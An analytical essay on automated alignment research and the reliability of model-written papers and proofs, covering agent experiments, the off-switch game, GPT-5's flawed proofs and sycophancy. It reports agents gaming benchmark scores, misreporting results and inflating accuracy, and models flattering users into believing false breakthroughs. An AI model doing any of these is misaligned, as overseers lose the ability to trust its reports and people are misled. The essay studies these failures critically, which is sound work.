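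David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought that the agent had hand-picked the five main traits and measured them in a weak and possibly circular way. Automated reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working, and over more than a dozen rounds the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but left the design mostly unchanged. Africa found the result "dense and heavily hedged". The caveats, which usually suggest a careful author, made it harder to see that the experiment was weak.

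Both agents had ample time. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on one after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, though it had 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues also searched the code and logs for results that the agents had invented or misrepresented, and found no significant case in the final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agents, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. Both main agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and one ran a test of a rival method that overturned its own main result. These agents behaved much better than the models that OpenAI's system cards describe as falsely claiming to have finished their work. Checking the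 numbers in the two papers therefore wouldn't have revealed their flaws.

The team repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find and use a real dataset that had changed over time. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing different ideas in experiments too small to be conclusive.

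Two questions are a narrow basis for conclusions about research agents in general. The reviewers knew that a model had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Several members of the core team are known for their openly stated view that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative claim. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days, so the scores can't be compared with a person's under those conditions.

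The reviewers' specific objections carry more weight than the scores, because other experts can check the objections. For now, they can do this only for the personality study. Kirgis and colleagues have held back the agent's version of the alarm study because the original paper isn't public yet.

Larger evaluations reach similar conclusions. *Beyond Final Scores* concludes that current agents work more like engineering optimisers than fully autonomous researchers. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve results on 20 scientific benchmarks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved an average relative improvement of 10.4%. It relied on standard techniques such as longer training, larger models and a different learning-rate schedule, work that the paper calls "auto-engineering, not auto-research".

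### Alignment problems with a score

Engineering of this kind can still be useful for alignment if someone has defined a score that measures progress on the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to do this with weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that Burns and colleagues studied in 2023. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, (*r* − *w*)/(*s* − *w*), where *w* is the weak teacher's score, *s* is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and *r* is the strong model's score with the new method. If *w* is 60% and *s* is 80%, a method that reaches 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

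Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people can in a week, but the difference is still striking.

The methods didn't all work in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the full report it had recovered 0.78, well below the best. The team tested only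 one idea, and it suspects that its simple way of scoring answers caused the disappointing result.

Some agents also gamed the score by exploiting patterns in the data that revealed the answers, or by resubmitting until they got a better result by chance. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and that people will need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated research.

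Even without gaming, the 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked and saw the score each time. Test results therefore guided the search, as they did in the systems that Luo and colleagues examined. But luck can't plausibly explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the result on mathematics suggests that most of the gain was real for these small models.

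A later study, from August 2026, is more careful about this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small open models:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
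- social bias
- privacy violations
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

They chose these partly because public benchmarks already exist and partly because researchers' time limits progress on them. They also thought such work comparatively safe to automate because, they write, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works", whereas Bowkis and colleagues had warned about tasks on which people misjudge the results.

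For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't get a high score by neglecting one benchmark.

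Other safeguards address the faults Luo and colleagues found. The agents never saw the test questions. The system froze each short paper before any results came in, so an agent couldn't rewrite its reasons afterwards. A monitor checked that the code did what the paper described. The team also held out one benchmark per fault and never mentioned it to the agents.

According to the PDF version of Chen and colleagues' paper, the best methods achieved between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the possible improvement. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the benchmark hidden from the agents. The team then used Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the worst of it. The improved models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

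To compare the agents with humans, the team paid 28 researchers to propose methods. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours and proposed 30 ideas covering seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison favours the agents. The researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't see how it did or adjust it, while the agents improved theirs over many rounds. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. This isn't surprising, since the researchers had no chance to notice such damage. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, while there were only a handful of human ideas per fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both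 problems and say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, and the evidence supports that.

Chen and colleagues also searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had simply rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. The true number could be higher because the search relied on another model to detect cheating, and they warn that an agent that tried harder to win might hide it better.

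### When a score protects against error

A score alone offers little protection, but it is much more trustworthy when the agent doesn't run the test. The AI Scientist v2 was also scored on plain accuracy on a fixed task, but it reported 100% on a test where a legitimate method would get about 80%. It had loaded the data, run the test and written up the result itself. In the August study, the agent handed over a trained model and a separate program tested it, so the agent couldn't substitute an easier dataset.

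The final check must also use evidence that played no part in choosing the winner. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to audit, so they treat the Petri audit, which they didn't use to choose anything, as the real test. In another experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its audit score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Because the agent was working to raise that score, the audit was not an independent check on the result.

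Even with both precautions, a test detects only what its designers built it to detect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But with only 200 to 300 questions in each area, a method could lower a score by up to roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't certify that they are unchanged. Agents that look only for higher safety scores will tend to reduce other abilities as far as such a check allows.

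Benchmark results can also differ from those of broader tests of the same fault. When the team made agents propose more unusual methods, the new methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the usual ones. But in the audit, the new method for power seeking did much better than its predecessor, while the new method for sycophancy did worse. In another trial, agents that worked on a single benchmark produced a method that didn't generalise. Using several benchmarks from different sources makes that failure less likely, but they can all miss the same thing.

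The benchmarks therefore replace fallible human judgment only in ranking the methods. People chose the benchmarks, inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each, and set the limit for acceptable damage. If they judged wrongly, the agents will search through 150 methods for one that does well on the wrong measure, even if they make no errors in the search. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that designing evaluations will become the main bottleneck as agents take over proposing and testing ideas.

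Objective scores are most useful for faults that researchers already understand well enough to measure in several independent ways. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Such faults could become dangerous in more capable models, and agents that work by improving a score would have none to improve.

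The personality question has a similar problem, because there is no agreed score for whether a set of traits is a good way to describe a model, and much of the research consists of settling that. One could score the finished paper instead, but current tools for this are crude. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an automated reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to human papers that the ICLR conference had accepted and 5.34 to those it had rejected. Papers by the agent Claude Code averaged 5.45. Because the gap between accepted and rejected papers is so small, an agent that learnt to raise this score could easily do so without doing better research.

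## Errors in model-written proofs and conceptual arguments

A theoretical paper usually has no benchmark score to check, so readers must judge from the text alone whether its conclusion follows and whether it answers the question they care about.

A proof fails if one of its steps is false. Even a valid proof can mislead if its author relies on an unstated assumption, defines a word in a way that misses what people mean by it, or proves something irrelevant to the claim. These errors don't make the writing less clear, as a small example from alignment theory shows.

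### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that could stop a human from switching it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

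These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human always decides correctly, only a good action goes ahead, so waiting is better, with an average value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

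Now suppose the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, which simplifies to 6 − 10*e*. Once *e* exceeds 0.4, this is less than the 2 the robot expects from ignoring the human.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the probability that the action is bad. This holds in general. If the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so waiting is better only when *e* is below 1 − *p*. The human must therefore err less often than the robot would by acting without waiting. For example, a robot that is 95% sure its action is good shouldn't wait for a human who errs 10% of the time.

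A model asked to summarise the game might write this (invented) passage:

> The agent is uncertain about what the human wants, so the human's decision carries information the agent lacks. The human will switch the agent off if its action is harmful and let it proceed if the action is beneficial. Deferring preserves the benefits and avoids the harm, so an uncertain agent always defers.

The passage reads well, and its conclusion follows from what comes before. But the second and third sentences, which look like a description of how the game works, are true only if *e* = 0, and nothing marks this as an assumption.

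The mistake is in the invented summary. The original paper apparently allowed for human error, because *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original's formula for human irrationality as usually unrealistic. The later paper works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics.

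The same game can produce the other kinds of failure. An author might compare waiting with switching off, solve 6 − 10*e* > 0, and conclude that the robot should wait as long as the human errs less than 60% of the time. The algebra is right, but the conclusion is false because the robot could also act and get 2. Another author might define a "safe" robot as one that never disables its off switch, which would count a robot as safe even if it lied to the human about the action.

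An author might state a theorem about shutdown with all its assumptions and cite it as evidence that a particular chatbot will accept shutdown. But the theorem is about an agent that weighs probabilities about what a human wants and acts for that human's benefit. It is irrelevant to the chatbot unless someone shows that the chatbot works this way.

A careful reader can catch the wrong comparison by redoing the sums, but has to think of something the text doesn't mention to notice that *e* is missing.

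### Five conjectures in 2025

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) record a model's errors in real proofs in unusual detail. In September 2025 they gave GPT-5, then new, five problems from their own speciality, with one or two relevant papers for each. They withheld their conjectures and gave no hints about the method. They meant the problems to be easy enough for a strong student to solve within a day.

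The problems concern submodular functions, which assign a value to every set of items and have diminishing returns. A tablet, for example, is worth less to someone who already owns a computer. Formally, *f*(*A*) + *f*(*B*) ≥ *f*(*A* ∪ *B*) + *f*(*A* ∩ *B*) for any two sets *A* and *B*. Finding the most valuable set that meets some constraint can take too long, so researchers look for fast algorithms and prove that the set each one finds is worth at least some fraction of the best possible.

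The first problem asked for such a guarantee when the value is the sum of two functions, only one of which is certain never to fall as items are added. GPT-5 reached the guarantee that Feldman and Karbasi expected, with fractions of 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) for that function and 1/*e* (about 37%) for the other, where *e* is now the mathematical constant. The proof was broadly right, but it closely followed a published one and skipped the parts that hadn't changed. GPT-5 also used an inequality that holds only under a certain condition, without mentioning or checking that condition.

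In the second problem, the algorithm was allowed to exceed the constraint by some factor to get within a fraction *ε* of the best value. A number *p* describes the type of constraint and is larger for more general types. Feldman and Karbasi had conjectured a factor of log(1/*ε*) to the base *p* + 1, rounded up. GPT-5 derived the same expression with the base 1 + 1/*p*. For *ε* = 0.25 and *p* = 3, the conjectured factor is 1 and GPT-5's is 5. The factor should grow as the constraint becomes more general, but the conjectured one shrinks. Feldman and Karbasi accepted that GPT-5 had refuted their conjecture.

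Even this proof contained a false step. GPT-5 wrote a chain of inequalities that, for *p* = 1 and *ε* = 0.25, becomes 0.25 ≤ 0.37 ≤ 0.25. The result holds without the middle term.

The third problem used a weaker form of diminishing returns, measured by a number *γ*. GPT-5 found the expected guarantee of 1 − *e*^(−*γ*), but left out so many steps that even experts would have found the proof hard to read. When Feldman and Karbasi asked for the full proof, they got one with only minor errors. For example, GPT-5 claimed that a function equals zero at the origin because it is never negative. This shows only that the value there is at least zero, which was enough for the proof.

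The fourth problem required GPT-5 to combine ideas from two papers. One uses a number *m* to measure how close a function is to never decreasing, and the other uses a number *γ* to relax submodularity. GPT-5 first restated known results for special cases. When asked for a guarantee that improves smoothly with both numbers, it ran for almost 12 minutes and returned what it called a "complete, self-contained proof" that the algorithm achieves at least *m*(1 − *e*^(−*γ*)) + (1 − *m*)*γ*/*e* of the best value.

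The proof is wrong. It relies on a tool that works for submodular functions but fails for the weaker kind in the question. It also drops a factor smaller than 1 from a lower bound, which makes the bound too high. At one doubtful inequality, GPT-5 added a justification for a different inequality. The formula looks convincing because, as GPT-5 pointed out, it gives a known result when *m* = 1, when *m* = 0 and when *γ* = 1.

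The fifth problem imposed two constraints at once. GPT-5 proposed the algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind and claimed a guarantee of (*γ*/(*γ* + 2))². Its proof tracks how much of the best solution remains as the algorithm picks elements. With two constraints, each pick can remove two elements of the best solution, but GPT-5 counted only one. The algorithm as written could also run out of elements to pick halfway through and crash. After studying the attempt, Feldman and Karbasi decided the problem was harder than they had thought, and they no longer have a conjecture for it.

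They write that the wrong proofs for the last two problems looked plausible, even convincing, until examined in detail. The harmless errors in the first three proofs resemble the fatal ones. GPT-5 used an inequality in the first problem and a tool in the fourth without checking the condition each requires, and only the inequality's condition happened to hold. A reader who finds such a gap can't tell whether it matters without working through the mathematics.

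Feldman and Karbasi tested one model on five problems, a small sample that they attribute to the time it takes to check each proof. Some later accounts described the results less cautiously than they did. They called the first three solutions "nearly correct", while *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025), published a month later, reported that GPT-5 could solve three of the five problems.

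Models have improved a great deal since then. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes a test in which mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online. Experts refereed the answers of four AI systems that used models available in May 2026. On seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars. Someone who used all four systems without knowing the answers would still have had to work out which solutions to believe.

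According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI in December 2025 as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026, he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A computer could have caught the errors in GPT-5's fourth and fifth proofs if the proofs had been formal. In a formal proof, the author writes every definition and step in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. The program would also have stopped at the harmless errors. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so readers need to check that no "sorry" remains.

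In August 2026 OpenAI showed that models can produce new research that meets this standard. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announces ten results, and OpenAI says each solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs and that none contained a "sorry".

Lean guarantees that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the definitions and assumptions written there. People still have to judge whether these match the question. In the off-switch game, for example, an author could define the human as a function that allows an action exactly when its value *U* is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the average of *U* or than 0. In the example above, these three values are 6, 2 and 0. Lean would accept the proof, and the mathematics is right for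 any probabilities the robot might have.

The definition of the human now includes the assumption that the human never errs. This is an improvement on the fluent summary, because the author had to write the assumption down and a reader knows where to look for it. But Lean can't detect that no such human exists. Someone who hears only that a computer has verified that uncertain agents defer to humans will be misled as badly as a reader of the summary.

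A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof of a theorem that applies to nothing. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its work could learn to alter the statement until it is easy to prove. Researchers can prevent this by writing the formal statement themselves and not letting the model change it.

A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open because he personally didn't know of a solution.

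The August results also had a problem with credit for earlier work. One of them concerned soficity, a property of groups in algebra. Scientific American reports that Andreas Thom, who had worked on the problem, called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary". Another mathematician, Fournier-Facio, said that OpenAI's first press release left out two recent papers that led up to the solution, although the company's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in their paper.

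Specialists in pure mathematics can often agree on how to state a problem formally because it is already a precise question, whereas in alignment, finding the right statement can be most of the work. A formal version of the 2018 debate theorem would remove any doubt about the proof, but it would not show whether debate helps a real judge who gets tired or has biases.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

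On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

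The first errors were found within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the wrong sign, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

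The share of manuscripts with errors is probably higher than the 2.4% (17 manuscripts) that OpenAI changed, because it made those changes before most outside specialists could have read any of the manuscripts closely.

Mathematicians who have looked at parts of the collection disagree about its quality. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without formal proofs, which are the majority. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he saw were better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about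 one of his favourite problems.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven relevant and found just one formally verified. This rate is much lower than 42%, although 30 manuscripts from one field may not be representative of the rest.

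The boldest claims include a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem about how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings. By late November, no independent confirmation of any of the best-known claims seems to have appeared. Experts often need months or years to check a major proof, so the lack of confirmation doesn't suggest that the claims are wrong.

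Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI has given only statistics on how many it attempted. The failures matter for judging the proofs that nobody has formalised. Suppose, for illustration, that a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 360, and produces a convincing false proof for 1% of the other 3,640. That adds about 36 false proofs to the 360 good ones, so about 9% of the apparent solutions are wrong. Readers can't estimate this share without knowing how the model behaves on problems it can't solve.

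OpenAI published its ten August results only with complete formal proofs, but in October it published more than half of its main results without them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an article about AI and mathematical discovery, describes trust in mathematics as shifting from referees to the Lean compiler. Most of OpenAI's collection doesn't yet have a formal proof or a referee's report.

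### Proofs that nobody can explain

Tao's essay predates the October release and is based on a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In it, he discusses what happens if AI becomes good at solving problems. He argues that mathematicians have always wanted solutions that are correct and clear, that other mathematicians absorb, and that eventually enter the textbooks. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others, so the number of solved problems was a rough measure of them all. A model that optimises only for solved problems can raise that number without advancing the other goals.

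He sees signs of this in the database of Erdős problems, which already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for them. Some of the people who submitted these proofs have said they aren't qualified to do so themselves.

Tao finds that such texts have almost flawless spelling and grammar, but that they often dwell on trivial steps, hurry past or even obscure the most interesting ones, and fail to relate the result to earlier work. He also warns that a proof can be too polished. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled, so the reader knows where to slow down. If a model writes the routine and difficult steps equally smoothly, the reader loses these cues. In the invented summary of the off-switch game, too, the questionable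 sentences read as smoothly as the rest.

These observations come from one very experienced reader, Tao, who expects models to get better at explaining proofs. He also used AI to search the literature, make diagrams, complete text and turn his lecture slides into the essay.

His rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if a computer had verified it. Martin Hairer, another leading mathematician, has a routine with a similar purpose. According to *From Solvers to Research*, he attacks the argument, traces its sources and rewrites it in his own words.

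Tao's main reason is that mathematics exists to help people understand. Alignment researchers also have a practical reason. If they rely on a theorem when releasing an AI system, somebody has to know what the theorem assumes and whether those assumptions hold for that system. Someone who can't explain the theorem probably can't judge this.

### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Much alignment writing contains no theorem, so Lean can't check it. There doesn't seem to be a study in which experts go through model-written conceptual arguments in alignment and list the errors in each, as Feldman and Karbasi did for proofs. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that the best models already seemed decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, but this was only his impression.

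He worries about conceptual work because people can test it only by thinking and arguing. He is more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people judge ordinary science fairly well. He also expects commercial incentives to help, since companies want AI that can do reliable work in biology or engineering and so have strong reasons to solve the same evaluation problems. But he cautions that mistakes in those fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment research, and that the solutions may arrive only after AI has begun to speed up its own development, when little time is left.

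He proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. He distinguishes two ways to evaluate research, and experiments could improve both. One is for people to examine the research itself with help from AI, for instance by dividing a long argument into parts that assistants check separately, or by having two models debate it. Automated researchers could run many experiments to find out which kinds of help, including ones nobody has thought of yet, lead judges to the right answer.

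People can also examine the process that produced the research. They often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and they consider this when reading the result. Such evidence is harder to get for a model. Experiments could provide some by testing how a model behaves on tasks that people can check, and whether it behaves the same way on other kinds of task. Interpretability research could also show more of what happens inside the model.

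### Testing an evaluator without the answers

Researchers test an evaluation method by comparing its results with the right answers. They usually don't have the right answers to conceptual questions, so it is hard to see how they could confirm that a new method is better. Carlsmith concedes that the truth is harder to establish in conceptual areas and that experts agree less about what counts as good research. Part of his answer is to study the methods on less conceptual questions and hope that the findings also apply to more conceptual ones.

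An AI reviewer that does well on questions with known answers may miss many more flaws in conceptual arguments, and testing it on known answers would not reveal this. Suppose that 20% of arguments contain a serious flaw, and that the reviewer passes every sound argument and catches 90% of the flawed ones on questions with known answers. If it also catches 90% on conceptual questions, about 2.4% of the conceptual arguments it passes are flawed. If it catches only 40%, the figure is about 13%.

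A model's reliability on simple proofs may not carry over easily to harder ones. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for all three problems that needed a single line of reasoning, but failed on both problems that required it to combine ideas. All five problems came from the same narrow area of mathematics. Two failures by a 2025 model prove little about current models, but someone who had checked only the first three proofs could have trusted GPT-5 too much.

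Researchers can partly get around the lack of answers by planting flaws in sound arguments. For example, they could remove an assumption such as "the human never errs" and see whether reviewers notice that the conclusion no longer follows. They don't need to know how to align a powerful AI system to know that the altered version is worse. But they can only plant the kinds of flaw they already know about, and a reviewer that catches all of those might still miss a kind nobody has described.

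Researchers could also test reviewers on conceptual questions that experiments have since answered. Reviewers would judge the original arguments, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the experimental results. However, an AI reviewer might remember the results from its training data. The questions that became testable may also have been easier than those that are still conceptual.

In Carlsmith's defence, people already rely on human experts to judge conceptual work, though nobody has confirmed that they do it well either. He wants AI systems that match the best human experts, which is a much lower standard than certainty. But this standard is still hard to apply to alignment, because experts disagree about which existing research is good. A model trained on people's approval may also have learnt to write arguments that exploit their weaknesses as judges, and experience with human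 authors is a poor guide to such arguments.

The objection therefore doesn't defeat the proposal. Experiments could well improve the evaluation of conceptual work, but the evidence of improvement would be indirect, and weakest for unfamiliar kinds of error. How much this matters depends on how soon people need the conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best humans without any major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. Most of the harder conceptual questions could then wait until people can judge the answers better. But people couldn't put off deciding whether such a system is safe enough to use, which Carlsmith regards as a partly conceptual question too.

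## Why authors and readers miss the flaws

Errors like these do little harm if the author notices them before publishing or readers notice them soon afterwards, but using a model makes both less likely. The author has often watched the idea develop over a long conversation in which the model kept agreeing, and readers see only finished prose that rarely shows where the work is weak.

### How a long chat misleads an author

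In September 2025 the LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* for people who believe they have made a discovery with a model's help. Typically, the person has talked with the model for more than eight turns, or has left its memory of earlier chats on. The model has helped develop the idea, perhaps by writing code or putting it into mathematical terms, and has agreed that it is important. It may also have praised the person's brilliance, assured them that they aren't crazy, and treated their doubts as a sign that the idea is right. The subject is often physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness, and the person has usually published no peer-reviewed research in the area.

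Sycophancy might lead a model to agree with a bad idea, and repetition makes the agreement far more convincing. Suppose someone thinks their idea has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and assumes that the model endorses right ideas three times as often as wrong ones. One endorsement should raise the chance to only 0.3%. Ten endorsements, if treated as independent, multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, and raise the chance to 98%. But all ten come from the same model in the same conversation, and after the first few, the model is continuing a discussion that already assumes the idea is right. If the model would have agreed whether or not the idea was right, the ten endorsements provide no evidence for it.

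eggsyntax therefore recommends starting again with a leading model that hasn't seen the conversation, with memory and personalisation switched off. The person should decide in advance how much weight to give the answer, attach a document that sets out the idea and the evidence, and ask whether the work is valid, whether it is new and whether the mathematics is right. The suggested prompt mentions that some people have fooled themselves in this way and asks whether the project is such a case. It doesn't reveal that the person asking is the author, because models often give authors validation instead of criticism.

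If a new model's answer is critical, the person will be tempted to show it to the original model. eggsyntax warns against this, since a model that has misled someone once will probably do it again by explaining why the criticism is wrong. The new model may also start to agree with the person once the conversation reveals what they want.

An idea that passes still needs an empirical test. eggsyntax asks for a specific, quantitative hypothesis and an experiment that could falsify it. The advice is to register the predictions publicly, run the experiment, and only then write the shortest possible account and ask others for comments.

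The post gives no figures on how often a fresh model catches a false discovery. A fresh model does not see the earlier conversation, but its training is much like the old model's, so it can miss the same persuasive errors. The experimental step also helps little with conceptual alignment work.

One commenter objected that much real science would fail this test, because scientists also collect observations without a hypothesis, build equipment and explain existing results. The commenter would ask instead whether the person knows the current state of the field and has worked hard to make the idea useful to others. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but worried that people who had fooled themselves would seize on any exception.

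Other readers mocked using models in science at all, and eggsyntax disagreed with them too, arguing that models had already produced a few novel ideas and that whether an idea is right depends on its content, not its source. OpenAI's ten formally verified results of August 2026 have since made it hard to dispute that models can produce novel ideas, at least in mathematics. eggsyntax also cited blind tests in which people rated models' research ideas at least as highly as human ones, but those ratings later turned out to be poor predictors of how well the ideas worked.

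### Approving a draft without reading it closely

Authors can miss a draft's flaws even when they don't believe they have made a breakthrough. In early 2026 Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, complained that the slop among new submissions was becoming more sophisticated. A user replied that the site should judge quality instead of asking whether a model had been involved. He was embarrassed by how long his comment had taken him, so he gave Claude Opus 4.6 Raemon's post and a few fragments of what he wanted to say. He added the result to his comment as the version he should have written, in about a tenth of the time.

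Raemon found the model's version almost empty. Its point was that the site needed a signal of quality, which everyone knew, and it left out the hard question of how to get one. The handwritten version at least included the question of why the site would welcome a heavily model-assisted post from a junior alignment researcher but not from an outsider. The user then reread the model's text, by his own account thoroughly for the first time, and changed his mind. It had looked good enough at first glance that he hadn't criticised it as he would his own writing, and he knew of no good way to catch himself doing this.

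This is an anecdote about one comment. Everyone involved knew which version the model had written, and Raemon admitted that a dislike of the style might have played a part. But the user's explanation is plausible. An author has to decide what a sentence should say in order to write it, but can approve a model's sentence just because nothing in it looks wrong.

Authors can miss a model's edits in the same way. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a moderator warns that models often rephrase, add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning, and that authors find this hard to notice because they skim over prose in the model's style. For example, a model might shorten a researcher's statement that a probe "picked up deception in our test" to "detects deception", which is a much stronger claim because it is no longer limited to one test.

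### What good prose used to show

Readers have never had time to check everything, so they have used the quality of the writing as a rough guide to the quality of the work. Clear prose was evidence of effort and competence, because explaining a technical result clearly took many hours and was hard to do without understanding it. But judging work this way was unfair to good researchers who struggled to write in English.

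Good writing stops being evidence that a paper is sound when everyone can write well. Suppose half of all papers are sound, and 80% of the sound ones but only 30% of the unsound ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 73% chance of being sound. If language models raise both percentages to 95%, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for a paper picked at random.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., *Science*, December 2025) looked for such a change in 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology), and 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

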